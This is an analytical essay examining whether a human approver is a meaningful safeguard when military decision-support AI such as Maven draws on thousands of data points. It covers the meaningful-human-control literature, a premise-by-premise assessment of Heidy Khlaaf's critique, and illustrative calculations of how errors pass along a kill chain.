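# Is a "human in the loop" a meaningful safeguard when military AI draws on thousands of data points?

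## What the person in the loop is meant to do

In a video of 11 March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East as head of US Central Command, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and also on what not to shoot and when (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026). He was speaking about artificial intelligence in the war against Iran, which had begun on 28 February and in which American forces had by then hit more than 5,500 targets. He also said AI tools had cut processes that used to take hours, sometimes days, to seconds, but he named no system. The military has reportedly used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining intelligence and managing targets, together with Anthropic's AI model Claude. At a Pentagon briefing in April, Cooper said that "Humans are always in the loop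 in this process" (*US highlights AI use in Iran operations*, 2026).

The promise is that a person has final authority over whether to fire a weapon, however much of the work software does. Cooper did not say what that person sees, how long they have to decide, or how often they refuse. The promise's value as a safeguard depends on all three.

### The loop and the systems in it

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites legal scholars who use "the loop" to mean an algorithmic decision-making process. With a human *in* the loop, a system may not act on a target until a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human *out of* the loop takes no further part once the system is running.

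These labels hide some differences. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) uses a finer scale of five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first level, a person picks the targets and starts every attack. At the second, a program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, a program selects the target and a person must approve it. The second and third levels both put a human in the loop, though choosing among options requires more of a person than approving or rejecting one. At the fourth, a program attacks while a person supervises and can abort (a human on the loop), and at the fifth, it attacks with nobody involved after activation. Amoroso and Tamburrini want the first two levels as the default. They would allow the third only as an internationally agreed exception, for instance where people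 have already chosen the targets at the planning stage and the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed since. On their view, then, the human approval that armed forces commonly offer as reassurance is already a reduced form of control.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Red Cross's *Autonomous weapons systems* (ICRC, 2016) uses much the same definition. A decision support system is software that combines intelligence and proposes or ranks options, such as targets, for people to decide on. The difference is the human in the loop. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026), retired Air Force Lieutenant General David Deptula, the principal attack planner of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguished AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. Heidy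 Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, told Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026) that she considers the separation superficial in practice.

### From data to approval

The kill chain is the sequence of steps from gathering data to striking a target and assessing the result. Take an invented case, a warehouse that may hold missiles. Armed forces divide the work in different ways, but in outline it goes like this:

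1. A drone photographs the warehouse, an antenna picks up phone calls nearby, and an old database entry gives the building's use. Each of these items is a data point. Commanders and intelligence staff decide where to point the sensors.
2. Software marks trucks in the images and translates the calls. The people who built and configured it decided beforehand what counts as a detection.
3. A decision support system combines the results and puts the warehouse on a list of proposed targets, with a score or a rank. This output is the recommendation. An analyst decides whether to take it further.
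4. Intelligence staff carry out target vetting, a check of the accuracy of the intelligence behind the proposed target. They decide whether the case for the warehouse holds up.
5. Planners choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians, and a military lawyer advises on whether the attack would be lawful.
6. The approver, the person whose consent is needed before anyone acts on the recommendation, says yes or no. This may be a commander or an officer to whom the commander has delegated the decision.
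7. A crew launches the weapon, and analysts assess what it hit.

The approver comes late in this sequence, so their decision depends on choices others have already made. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis that divides the chain into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the execution of an attack, and concludes that there is no single decision-maker. It gives the example of software that only sorts contacts into friendly and hostile, but whose labels may lead people further down the chain to use force. In the warehouse case, a phone call mistranslated in the second step can reach the approver in the sixth as a fact about the building.

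### Three jobs for one person

Amoroso and Tamburrini assign three functions to human control, which they derive from the main objections to autonomous weapons. It must act as a fail-safe, preventing a malfunction from causing an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. It must ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy fighters. And it must make it possible to hold someone responsible when an attack breaks the law. Although they were writing about weapons, a person who approves an AI recommendation has the same three jobs, which are to catch errors, make the legal and moral judgement, and bear responsibility.

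Catching errors involves questions of fact, such as whether the warehouse holds missiles or whether anybody lives on the upper floor. An approver does this job only by noticing a mistake in the recommendation.

Judging whether an attack is proportionate is a different kind of job. The law of war forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and no formula determines what counts as excessive. Article 36 observed in *Killer Robots* (2013) that this takes a moral judgement, and two officers who agree on every fact may still disagree about the strike. But this job depends on the one before it. If a commander weighs a missile store against the life of a night watchman, without knowing that a family lives upstairs, he has not judged the attack that will actually take place.

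Bearing responsibility requires much less, only an identifiable person who had the authority to decide. Some accounts of the human in the loop stress this role. DiNapoli, for example, cites an IBM guide according to which such arrangements help ensure that a person is accountable for what an AI system does. But a person can be accountable without being able to catch errors. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to the driver in a difficult situation on the motorway. The driver has neither the time nor the awareness of the road to prevent the crash, yet takes the blame for a design fault. An officer who must approve the warehouse strike within moments, without seeing the records behind the recommendation, is in the same position and would be accountable for the strike without catching the mistranslated phone call.

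### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase entered the debate as a response to a promise much like Cooper's. On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor, a British defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The next month Article 36, a British organisation that works on legal controls for weapons, replied in *Killer Robots*, which welcomed the pledge and asked what it excluded. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had called it "only a small technical step" from attacks that a person authorises to an unmanned aircraft that fires based on its own sensors, and had said this could be entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the legal requirements. Article 36 also argued that nobody imagines even a fully autonomous weapon operating without a human who sets some parameters of its mission, and if that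 counts as human control, the pledge rules out almost nothing.

Article 36 therefore called for *meaningful* human control over *individual attacks* and listed its minimum requirements. The operator and those who plan the attack need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the effects of the weapon and the reasons for proposing the object as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Although the paper was about autonomous weapons, the requirement to know why an object was proposed as a target fits decision support systems closely.

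Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, credit Article 36 with the first use of the phrase "meaningful human control", but Amoroso and Tamburrini trace it to an earlier work, Adams (2001), *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*. Article 36 turned the phrase into a demand on governments, and by 2014 it had become a major theme of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The phrase lost precision as it spread. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, remarked in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over weapons, over some of their functions or over each strike. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still find no universally accepted definition.

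There is more agreement on what falls short. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the Geneva talks, start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a human who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The United States prefers to speak of "appropriate levels of human judgment", but its delegation to the same talks, quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh's *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), said that an operator who only reflexively presses a button to approve the strikes that a system recommends exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". The delegation was arguing that direct control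 does not guarantee judgement, and that automation can sometimes serve judgement better. Still, a campaign group that wants a ban and a government that wants room for autonomous weapons both reject the idea that a person's mere presence is enough.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later offered a reason why it is not enough. They argue, in Liu and Xu's summary, that a person controls an action only if the process that leads to it responds to reasons for and against the action, and if that process is the person's own. If the officer would have said yes to the warehouse whatever the evidence, the approval was not a response to reasons.

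### Five conditions for a meaningful review

One can draw five conditions for a meaningful review from this literature, though none of these works sets out all five: authority to refuse, time, information, competence and independent evidence. The list omits accountability, which most of the works include, because that is one of the approver's jobs and, as the driver's case shows, a person can be accountable without being able to review anything. It also omits the system's reliability, which affects how many errors there are to catch but is not part of the review.

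Authority to refuse means that a refusal takes effect. Liu and Xu hold that people must keep the ability to reject or alter what an AI system proposes, and that their choice must actually shape the outcome. A formal veto meets this requirement on paper, but organisations surely differ in whether an officer can use it day after day without having to justify each refusal to an impatient superior.

Van Diggelen and colleagues state that control is meaningful only when the person has enough time both to become aware of the context and to decide. Roff and Moyes add that the person must act while the information is still current. If an approver spends a week studying the warehouse, the building may change hands in the meantime, leaving even a careful judgement out of date.

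Operators need more information than a picture and a score. Amoroso and Tamburrini ask that operators have access to a system's sources, in a form that people can understand, and to an explanation of why it proposes a given course of action. They concede that the neural networks behind much current AI mostly cannot provide this. Horowitz and Scharre say the operator needs enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful.

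Competence allows a person to use the time and the information. Horowitz and Scharre require proper training, and Amoroso and Tamburrini say it should cover the system's known and likely limits and include practice in resisting automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking or weighing other evidence. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) similarly concludes from the recent war that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

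The last condition, independent evidence, has the least support in the literature. Independent evidence is information about a target that did not pass through the system or the records it used. Roff and Moyes come close to this condition when they list the verifiability of information among the things that give people confidence in that information. Khlaaf does too when she warns that people accept recommendations "without corroborating that evidence". The case for making it a separate condition is that when a record is wrong, more information of the same origin cannot expose the error. If the database entry for the warehouse is out of date, an approver who opens the system's sources will see that the entry supports the recommendation and become more confident. A fresh photograph or a call to someone who knows the street can expose the error.

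Horowitz and Scharre describe a case that suggests this standard shouldn't be too strict. A fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers, yet they count the pilot as having meaningful control. If they are right, meaningful control doesn't always require ample time or independent evidence. Perhaps the pilot can do without them because the question is narrow and concerns a single object in the air, which well-tested instruments are tracking in real time. The warehouse case is harder because the recommendation combines records of different ages into a conclusion about what the building contains and who is inside, and an approver who looks only at the screen can't tell which records are out of date.

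## Heidy Khlaaf's argument, premise by premise

Heidy Khlaaf's background is in safety engineering, which tries to keep systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants from killing people when something fails. She told Democracy Now! in August 2026 that she had worked on nuclear, defence and aviation systems before joining OpenAI. She was a senior safety engineer there, according to the AI Now Institute's *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war* (2025). She now works for the institute, which campaigns on how companies and governments use AI, so she speaks as an advocate as well as an engineer. Her objection to the human in the loop applies the safety-engineering rule that a safeguard counts only if someone has shown that it works.

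### How safety engineers judge a safeguard

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) describes the usual procedure for systems whose failure can kill. Engineers list the hazards, or conditions that can lead to harm. They estimate the risk of each hazard from its probability and severity, and decide how much risk to tolerate. Where the risk is too high, they add a safety function, such as a valve that opens when the pressure in a tank climbs too far. They then set a target for the function's probability of failure on demand, which is how often it fails when needed. A valve that stays shut once in a thousand emergencies has a probability of 0.001, so it does not meet a stricter target.

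The same measure applies to an approver. The demand arises when a recommendation is wrong, and the safeguard fails when the approver approves it. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, and *m* the share of those that the approver lets through. Out of *N* recommendations, *N × e × m* become approved errors. If a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong, an approver who misses one error in twenty lets 5 through, and an approver who misses nine in ten lets 90 through.

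Khlaaf had already objected in the 2023 paper that developers obscure the risks by putting a person in the loop without saying in detail what that person is there to do. She uses a list of nine possible roles from the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, which separates correcting errors from providing accountability. A safety engineer would want a target for error correction and would not count accountability toward safety.

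In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that military AI, including decision support systems, should meet the kind of risk thresholds that democratic governments settled on for earlier dangerous technologies. Their model is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of everyday risks that people already accept. Starr thought technologists should measure risk and society should decide how much to accept, and Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now do both. His figure doesn't carry over directly to targeting systems, because armed forces use them to kill people on purpose. Somebody would have to set a tolerable rate of mistaken strikes instead.

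### The argument in her own words

Khlaaf made her case in interviews and short statements between April 2025 and August 2026. Put together, they yield this argument:

1. A recommendation draws on more data than a person can check.
2. Large models do not show why they produced it.
3. Operators have only seconds to decide.
4. People under that pressure tend to accept what the machine proposes.
5. The systems are often wrong.
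6. Therefore a person's approval is typically not a meaningful safeguard.

Khlaaf's remark about the amount of data is the oldest. In *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, O'Donnell (2025) reported in MIT Technology Review on a unit of Marines in the Pacific that had tried using generative AI to interpret intelligence. In a passage that the AI Now Institute reproduces, Khlaaf told him that when a model relies on thousands of data points, it "wouldn't really be possible for a human to sift through" them to check whether the output was wrong. The magazine repeated the quotation days later in *Phase two of military AI has arrived*, adding that the problem grows as systems rely on more data. Khlaaf was talking about intelligence analysis, and later applied the same doubt to the approval of targets.

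In an interview of 18 March 2026, PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), Khlaaf called many of the models "black boxes" because of their enormous scale. She also said that Palantir's Maven platform obscures which output comes from AI and makes a decision hard to trace. Better software could fix the platform, but the models would still be opaque. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) add that military and safety-critical systems require traceability, a documented record of everything that went into development. Commercial models lack it because nobody can fully trace the data and human labour behind them. If an adversary has planted false documents in the training data, the approver cannot see it.

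Khlaaf argues that the pace at which armies want to use Maven creates conditions that encourage automation bias. Operators "typically only have a few seconds", she told PBS. Decades of research have found the bias, and she says it persists even where the law requires people to check.

On error, Khlaaf's interviews give accuracy rates between 25 and 60 percent for various systems. "AI outputs are not facts; they're predictions", she told Gizmodo, in a passage reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *The destruction in Gaza*. The Maven figure she cited to PBS came from an investigation she dated to two years earlier, so it describes an older version of the system. Better models could overturn this premise more easily than the other four. She also compared 50 percent accuracy to flipping a coin, which is only right for a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely. Software that picked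 the right building out of a thousand half the time would do far better than chance, though it would still be wrong far too often to justify firing on its choices.

### Which premises carry the conclusion

The amount of data does not by itself settle whether human review is a meaningful safeguard, because a reviewer can refute a conclusion without reading everything behind it. Even if nobody can audit how the system reached a recommendation, a reviewer can still test it against independent evidence, such as a new photograph of the warehouse.

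Opacity isn't enough either, as the example of the fighter pilot with well-tested instruments shows. But it makes the amount of data a worse problem, because an approver who doesn't know which of several thousand records was decisive doesn't know which fact to check first.

The shortage of time also rules out the photograph. Nobody can order a new image or phone a source in a few seconds, and few people could read even a short, clear file that quickly. If operators really have only seconds, they cannot check the facts, and this conclusion does not depend on any claim about psychology. But armed forces could remove this obstacle by slowing down, and it applies only to the person who gives final approval. Intelligence staff and lawyers work on the target before then, and they may have had hours.

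Official replies rely on those earlier stages. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman quoted in The Telegraph India's *Mean Machines*, said AI tools "assist human experts in a rigorous process" that follows policy, doctrine and law. Arab News' *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* reports Israel's position that an intelligence analyst independently verifies every target. In the same article, Lubin, a former Israeli intelligence analyst, replies that the number of targets would have made proper verification impossible. Khlaaf's argument therefore holds only if the people at those earlier stages work under much the same conditions as the approver, an assumption she leaves mostly unstated. Lubin gives a reason to believe this about Israel in Gaza. For the American process, neither Khlaaf nor Hawkins gives the figures needed to settle this, such as the hours staff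 spend on each target or the share of proposals they reject.

Automation bias is a separate reason for Khlaaf's conclusion. If people accept a recommendation without looking, it makes no difference whether they had the time and information to check it. But the bias varies in strength, and an approver who misses three errors in ten is a much better safeguard than one who misses nine. Khlaaf herself described a case where review worked. She told Democracy Now! about an Associated Press investigation of Israel's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic. A model took a word for "payment" to mean "payload", and people ended up on a target list, but somebody caught the mistake. She worries about the times when operators under pressure don't check twice. The case is little help in estimating how often that happens, since outsiders mostly hear of mistakes that somebody noticed, but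 it shows that review can work.

In this argument, the high error rate bears on how much harm a weak safeguard allows, not on whether approval is a weak safeguard. If a system is wrong once in a thousand recommendations and the approver always says yes, there is one approved error per thousand. If a system is wrong half the time and a careful approver misses only one error in twenty, there are 25 per thousand. Someone could accept all of Khlaaf's claims about review and still prefer the accurate system with the approver who always says yes, though they would be giving up the approver's legal and moral judgement.

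Defenders of these systems can also point out that people make targeting errors without AI. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as the standard. They argue that AI fails in ways that differ unpredictably from human failure, so it should be held to the thresholds for dangerous technology even when it takes over human work. They note that the older literature on risk did not compare systems with people because human labour could not substitute for the systems it studied. But people can do the work of targeting software. Staff officers chose targets by hand for decades, and a commander who switches the software off goes back to them. Human performance may be a poor standard for certifying a system, but that commander still has to know which method kills fewer civilians by mistake.

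Khlaaf has become more pessimistic about human oversight. In April 2025 she said that a human in the loop is "not always a meaningful mitigation", and by March 2026 she was calling it "typically not a very meaningful solution". The later wording still allows exceptions, such as a planned strike on a fixed site that analysts have weeks to study. One good review therefore doesn't refute her claim, but evidence that approvers in real operations catch most wrong recommendations would refute it.

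Armed forces must provide that evidence under the rule of her discipline, because they present the approver as a safeguard. A commander might answer that wars do not wait for certification, and that officers have always depended on subordinates whose error rates nobody measured. That is a fair explanation of why the figure is missing, but it gives the public no reason to count the approver as a safeguard in the meantime.

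### Is the line between decision support and autonomous weapons superficial?

Khlaaf draws two further conclusions. The first is that the line between decision support and autonomous weapons is superficial in practice. In a written statement for Hendrix, Jahangir and Lennett (2026), *Key Questions on the Role of Technology*, she explained that the human in the loop, who often marks the difference between the two, is likely to be subject to automation bias. If that person defaults to the machine's choice, the machine has in effect selected the target.

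The best objection is that people still have a real veto. The approver can stop at a glaring mistake, and a commander can halt the whole process by telling the approvers to stop. Whoever caught the "payment" error used this power, though it may have been someone earlier in the chain. The veto also offers protection in novel situations, where Khlaaf expects AI to fail, because a person may notice that something is odd even if they can't say what the software got wrong.

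The dispute becomes a question of fact if we ask what would happen if an army replaced its human approvers with a device that approved every strike, and kept everything else the same. The distinction is superficial if the same buildings would be hit, but not if the human approvers would have stopped a tenth of the strikes. The answer may well differ between two units with the same software, and between a quiet month and the first day of a war. Khlaaf's words "in practice" suggest that she has such a test in mind. But she reports no refusal rates, so her claim is a prediction from automation bias and time pressure, and it can't be more certain than those premises.

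### If a model is too unreliable for one, is it too unreliable for the other?

Khlaaf's other conclusion came out of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic did not want the military to use its models in autonomous weapons, saying they were not accurate enough. Khlaaf replied in her statement for Hendrix and colleagues that if the models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they are also too unreliable for decision support.

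This follows only if the person in the loop adds little. If a model is wrong 100 times in a thousand and an approver catches 19 of every 20 errors, the combined process is wrong 5 times in a thousand. Someone could consistently accept that process while rejecting the model on its own, and engineers add safety functions for this reason. The inference therefore depends on her claim that the distinction is superficial, and anyone who thinks the human veto is an effective check can reject both the claim and the inference.

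Another objection holds even if the approver is useless. How much error is tolerable depends on the task. Suppose software marks a hundred buildings for a drone to look at again, and half of them turn out to be of no interest. The drone wastes some flying time. If a weapon fired at the same hundred buildings, it would hit fifty wrong ones. "Decision support" covers the first use as well as systems that propose targets for immediate attack. Khlaaf's own method supports this objection. In 2023 she wrote that a general-purpose model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and she gave the example of a driving system that is safe on a motorway in clear weather but may not be safe in a city. By that standard, a model's failure in one use doesn't settle whether it is safe enough for another.

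She has a good reply, however, for the use she cares most about. When the software proposes a target and an officer confirms it within seconds, an error leads to the same strike as it would with an autonomous weapon, so the tolerance for error should be about the same. This inference is sound for that use, but not for software that only suggests where to look.

Khlaaf also makes the broader claim in that statement that language models fall far short of the reliability that defence systems have long required, "regardless of oversight levels". This claim depends only on how often the models are wrong and which threshold one applies, not on either of the two conclusions. She told PBS that defence procurement is also becoming less rigorous, because companies now often evaluate their own systems, whereas independent verification used to be the rule.

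### The charge that armies use AI to evade accountability

Some of Khlaaf's criticism concerns what happens after a strike. In March 2026 she said that relying on AI could be a way for militaries to avoid accountability for mistakes, according to the AI Now Institute's *U.S. military is using AI to help plan Iran air attacks*. She also called the appeal to speed "a cover for indiscriminate targeting". In August she told Democracy Now! that AI systems "are often used to launder accountability". Her charge is that nobody can establish afterwards what went wrong, and that militaries want it that way.

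There is decent evidence for the effect. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) recounts that when people pressed the US government about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Department of War said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. The NZ Herald cites a former senior Israeli military official who said that reports to senior leadership did not indicate whether a finding came from analysts or AI, which made it hard for officials to evaluate. Without a record of whether AI was used, an investigator cannot easily tell a deliberate attack from an intelligence failure or a model's error, a difficulty Khlaaf raised about the strike on the school in Minab. She told PBS that logging whether a recommendation came from AI is "quite a trivial engineering feature". If so, much of this obscurity results from a record-keeping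 choice that armed forces could reverse, though a log would not explain why the model made the recommendation.

The evidence for the motive is weaker, and Khlaaf has not shown the intention that "launder" suggests. On PBS, she described what would follow if the department was deliberately keeping no record, and added that the question of responsibility would remain even if nobody was trying to evade it. A log may also be missing because no official thought to ask for one when buying the system.

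Armed forces can reply that the human in the loop exists to keep someone accountable, since every approval has an officer's name on it. Khlaaf answers that the officer may have had no time to check and may not understand how the model fails, and so carries a responsibility that they are "probably not prepared for". She would place it with the designers and with those who choose to deploy a system despite knowing its error rate. The claims that AI leaves nobody accountable and that it puts too much on the operator can both be true of the same strike. The officer who approved it takes the blame, while the people who bought the system and set the pace escape it because no record shows what the software contributed.

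## How thousands of inputs become one recommendation, and what checking it would take

Khlaaf's phrase about thousands of data points, if anything, understates the volume. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and that the number has grown significantly since. One source may be a drone's video feed or a set of radars, and each can yield thousands of data points in a day. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery. No commander could review all this data, so every step between the sensor and the screen discards some of it, and the person approving a recommendation can check only what is left.

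### From the sensor to the screen

In July 2026, the AI Now Institute and Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, published *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, the interactive story Khlaaf went on Democracy Now! to discuss. It follows one target through six stages: sensors and data, surveillance, intelligence and identification, selection, strike, and post-strike assessment. The story is fictional, but AI Now and Airwars say that advanced militaries already use the AI it describes. In the story, an army watches a town in a neighbouring country and comes to suspect a 30-year-old man called Christo.

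The data is incomplete from the start. The army has "geofenced" a disused community centre, meaning it tracks the phone of anyone who enters, and it logs dozens of visits a day. Visitors without phones aren't logged. An approver who later reads that a suspect visited the building can't tell who else was there, or whether most of them came for something harmless.

Detection software turns pictures into labels. In the story, algorithms compare satellite images over time and flag twelve sites in a month for unusual activity, one of them because unmarked trucks come and go. Food deliveries to an empty building would also count as unusual. CSIS explains that in Maven, software trained to recognise objects puts a yellow box around a possible target in live video, and analysts remain responsible for validating the label. People who work closely with the images can catch failures. *Building the Tech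 Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed and had the developers improve it. Someone later in the process sees the label "truck" or "launcher" but not the blurred shape in the image. The label may come with a confidence figure, but *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026) warns that such figures are often dubious, because software can report a wrong classification with high confidence.

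According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), Maven's algorithms could reportedly identify a tank correctly about 60 percent of the time in good weather in 2024, and only 30 percent of the time in snow. If this means that they missed four tanks in ten in good weather, those tanks would usually not be attacked. How often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank is a separate figure that matters far more to civilians.

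Software reduces intercepted signals in a similar way. A phone enters the geofenced area and sends a text, which software intercepts and translates. The words "launching soon" trigger an emergency protocol. The analyst can see the original but doesn't speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. The text could be about a shop opening or a new football season, but someone who has only the English phrase can't tell.

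Then the system links records to a person. Telecoms data ties the SIM card to Christo. If he has lent the phone to a cousin, everything the army learns from it after that is about the wrong man. The link is a guess that two records belong to the same person, but the screen shows only a profile with a name and an age, which looks like knowledge about one individual.

The army's software further reduces each resident's profile to a score from 1 to 10 for how likely they are to belong to the opposing army, and it classes anyone at seven or above as a member. Christo scores a seven. Members of that army make up about 20 percent of his Instagram followers and 30 percent of his Facebook connections. He has called members six times in two weeks, and cameras have placed him near a major base three times. The software also found two posts that seemed to favour the army watching him, and two that might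 endorse the other side. The score doesn't show that the evidence was mixed or how close he came to falling below the threshold. The analyst can open the evidence, but has three minutes, skips part of it and confirms the score. The system then writes an intelligence report for the command, which quickly approves sending a surveillance drone.

The earlier conclusions affect how people interpret the drone's video, which shows four people loading large boxes onto trucks. Software classes them as military-aged males by their size and gait. Because of the translated text message, the analyst concludes that the boxes probably have to do with recent attacks, which the video alone would not suggest.

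Real systems may reduce the data further, by ranking options and by summarizing reports with a language model, before it reaches the screen. Maven can rank the aircraft available for a strike by time, distance and fuel, and it has reportedly ranked targets too. A ranked list leaves out entries below its cutoff, and it doesn't show whether the top entry is a strong case or merely the best of a weak set. A language model's summary can turn a cautious sentence in a field report, such as "a source who has been wrong before thinks the building may store rockets", into "reported rocket storage". The model may also add a false detail. The reader has to check the original documents to discover either error.

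Probasco notes that Maven restricts data and adapts its interface according to a user's role and clearance, so an approver may be unable to open a record that the analyst relied on. The use of AI may also go unrecorded, as with the 2024 strikes in Iraq. Central Command first told Airwars that there was no indication AI had been used in a strike on 2 February that year, then later said it could not tell.

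This chain from raw data to an approved target consists of separate tools with people working between them. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, corrects much of the press coverage, which describes the chain as a single machine. Maven hosts tools for tasks such as fusing intelligence, tracking objects and estimating collateral damage, and the level of automation differs from task to task. The people discard information too. An analyst who writes a one-page report from a thick file leaves most of it out.

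### Claude's reported role in Maven

Reports on the war in Iran differ on what the language model in this chain did. Citing two unnamed people, The Washington Post reported that "Maven, powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets", gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance (quoted in Reece, 2026). Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* says that Claude does not directly recommend targets. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it describes Claude as an add-on that helps synchronise Maven's other modules and models, much like a sophisticated interface.

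More outlets carry the Post's version, but that adds little weight to it because the technology news site The Decoder, The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) and others were passing on the same report. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives more detail, saying that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders and rank them by strategic importance.

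The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The phrase "Maven, powered by Claude" doesn't specify which component proposed the targets. Defense One argues that the parts of Maven that combine data and assess damage are older than any language model. This shows that Maven can work without Claude, but not what Claude did after Palantir added it. CSIS gives an intermediate account, in which language models let users question the system in ordinary language. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) also assigns Claude this role. But Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said language models can also absorb thousands of detections, find patterns across time and help develop courses of action. Software that does this influences which targets people consider, even if another module writes the list. The public evidence doesn't establish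 whether Claude did this in Iran. Another model may have replaced Claude since, because President Trump ordered federal agencies in early 2026 to move away from it within six months.

The approver needs a different check for each role. If Claude only turns an officer's question into a database search, a colleague can run the same search by hand and compare the results. If Claude picks a pattern out of thousands of detections, nobody can repeat the work by hand, so the staff need another way to find out whether the pattern is real.

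### How errors pass along the chain

Khlaaf described the kill chain on Democracy Now! as different types of algorithms "chained together", each with its own flaws and each feeding the next. Such a chain can be much less reliable than its parts. Suppose a recommendation depends on five steps: labelling an object, translating a message, linking a phone to a man, scoring him and summarising his file. Suppose also that each step, tested on its own, is right 90 percent of the time, and that the steps fail independently. The chance that all five are right is then 0.9^5, or about 59 percent, so about 41 in every 100 recommendations would contain at least one error.

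The 90 percent figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that the steps fail independently. All five steps would be right 90 percent of the time if their failures always fell on the same difficult cases, but only 50 percent of the time if no two failures ever fell on the same case. The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects errors along the way, and it treats every error as equally serious. A system that mistakes a van for a truck may still be right that the building is full of missiles.

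A later step can correct an earlier error if it brings in new information, as when a translator knows the dialect or an analyst watches the building for a day. If a single check catches four out of five of the 41 faulty recommendations and rejects none of the 59 sound ones, it removes about 33 and lets about 8 through. About 12 percent of the 67 that go forward are then faulty, down from 41 percent before the check.

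A later step that draws on the same information repeats the error and may make it look better supported. Suppose Christo's brother serves in the opposing army. Christo phones him, has online contact with his friends and drives him back to the base. The calls, contacts and trips look like three separate confirmations, but all three records exist because his brother is in that army.

Say, using made-up numbers, that an analyst starts from a one in ten chance that Christo is a member, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each type of record is three times as likely for a member as for anyone else. Three independent records multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, making them 3 to 1, a 75 percent chance. But if all three records stem from the brother, they should count only once, and the odds are 1 to 3, a 25 percent chance. Software that treats the records as independent would then present Christo as a probable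 fighter when the evidence suggests he is probably a civilian. An approver who opened all three records could still miss the error, because each record is accurate.

The last stage, assessing the strike, can also hide errors. If the staff assessing it copy the label "military-aged male" from the targeting file, they may record a dead civilian as a dead fighter. The army would then count a mistake as a success, and if developers later use such records to train or test the software, it will look more accurate than it is.

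### What it would cost to check

Suppose that each recommendation draws on 2,000 data points and that a reviewer spends ten seconds checking each data point. These figures are illustrative, and ten seconds is a low estimate, since nobody can verify a translated phone call that fast.

| What the reviewer does | One target | 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at each of 2,000 data points for 10 seconds | 5.6 hours | 5,600 hours |
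| Compares every pair of those data points for 10 seconds | 5,600 hours | 5.6 million hours |
| Studies one fresh image for 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 167 hours |

The pairs matter because some errors come from wrongly linking two accurate records. The phone register may be correct and the camera image sharp, but the man in the register may not be the man in the image. Two thousand items form about 2 million pairs (2,000 × 1,999 / 2). Most pairs contain unrelated items and a reviewer would skip them, but the reviewer first has to know which items the system joined.

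Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps ran its targeting cell with roughly 20 people. If 20 people did nothing but check inputs for eight hours a day, they would need about 35 days to cover the 1,000 targets. They could study fresh images of all 1,000 in just over a day.

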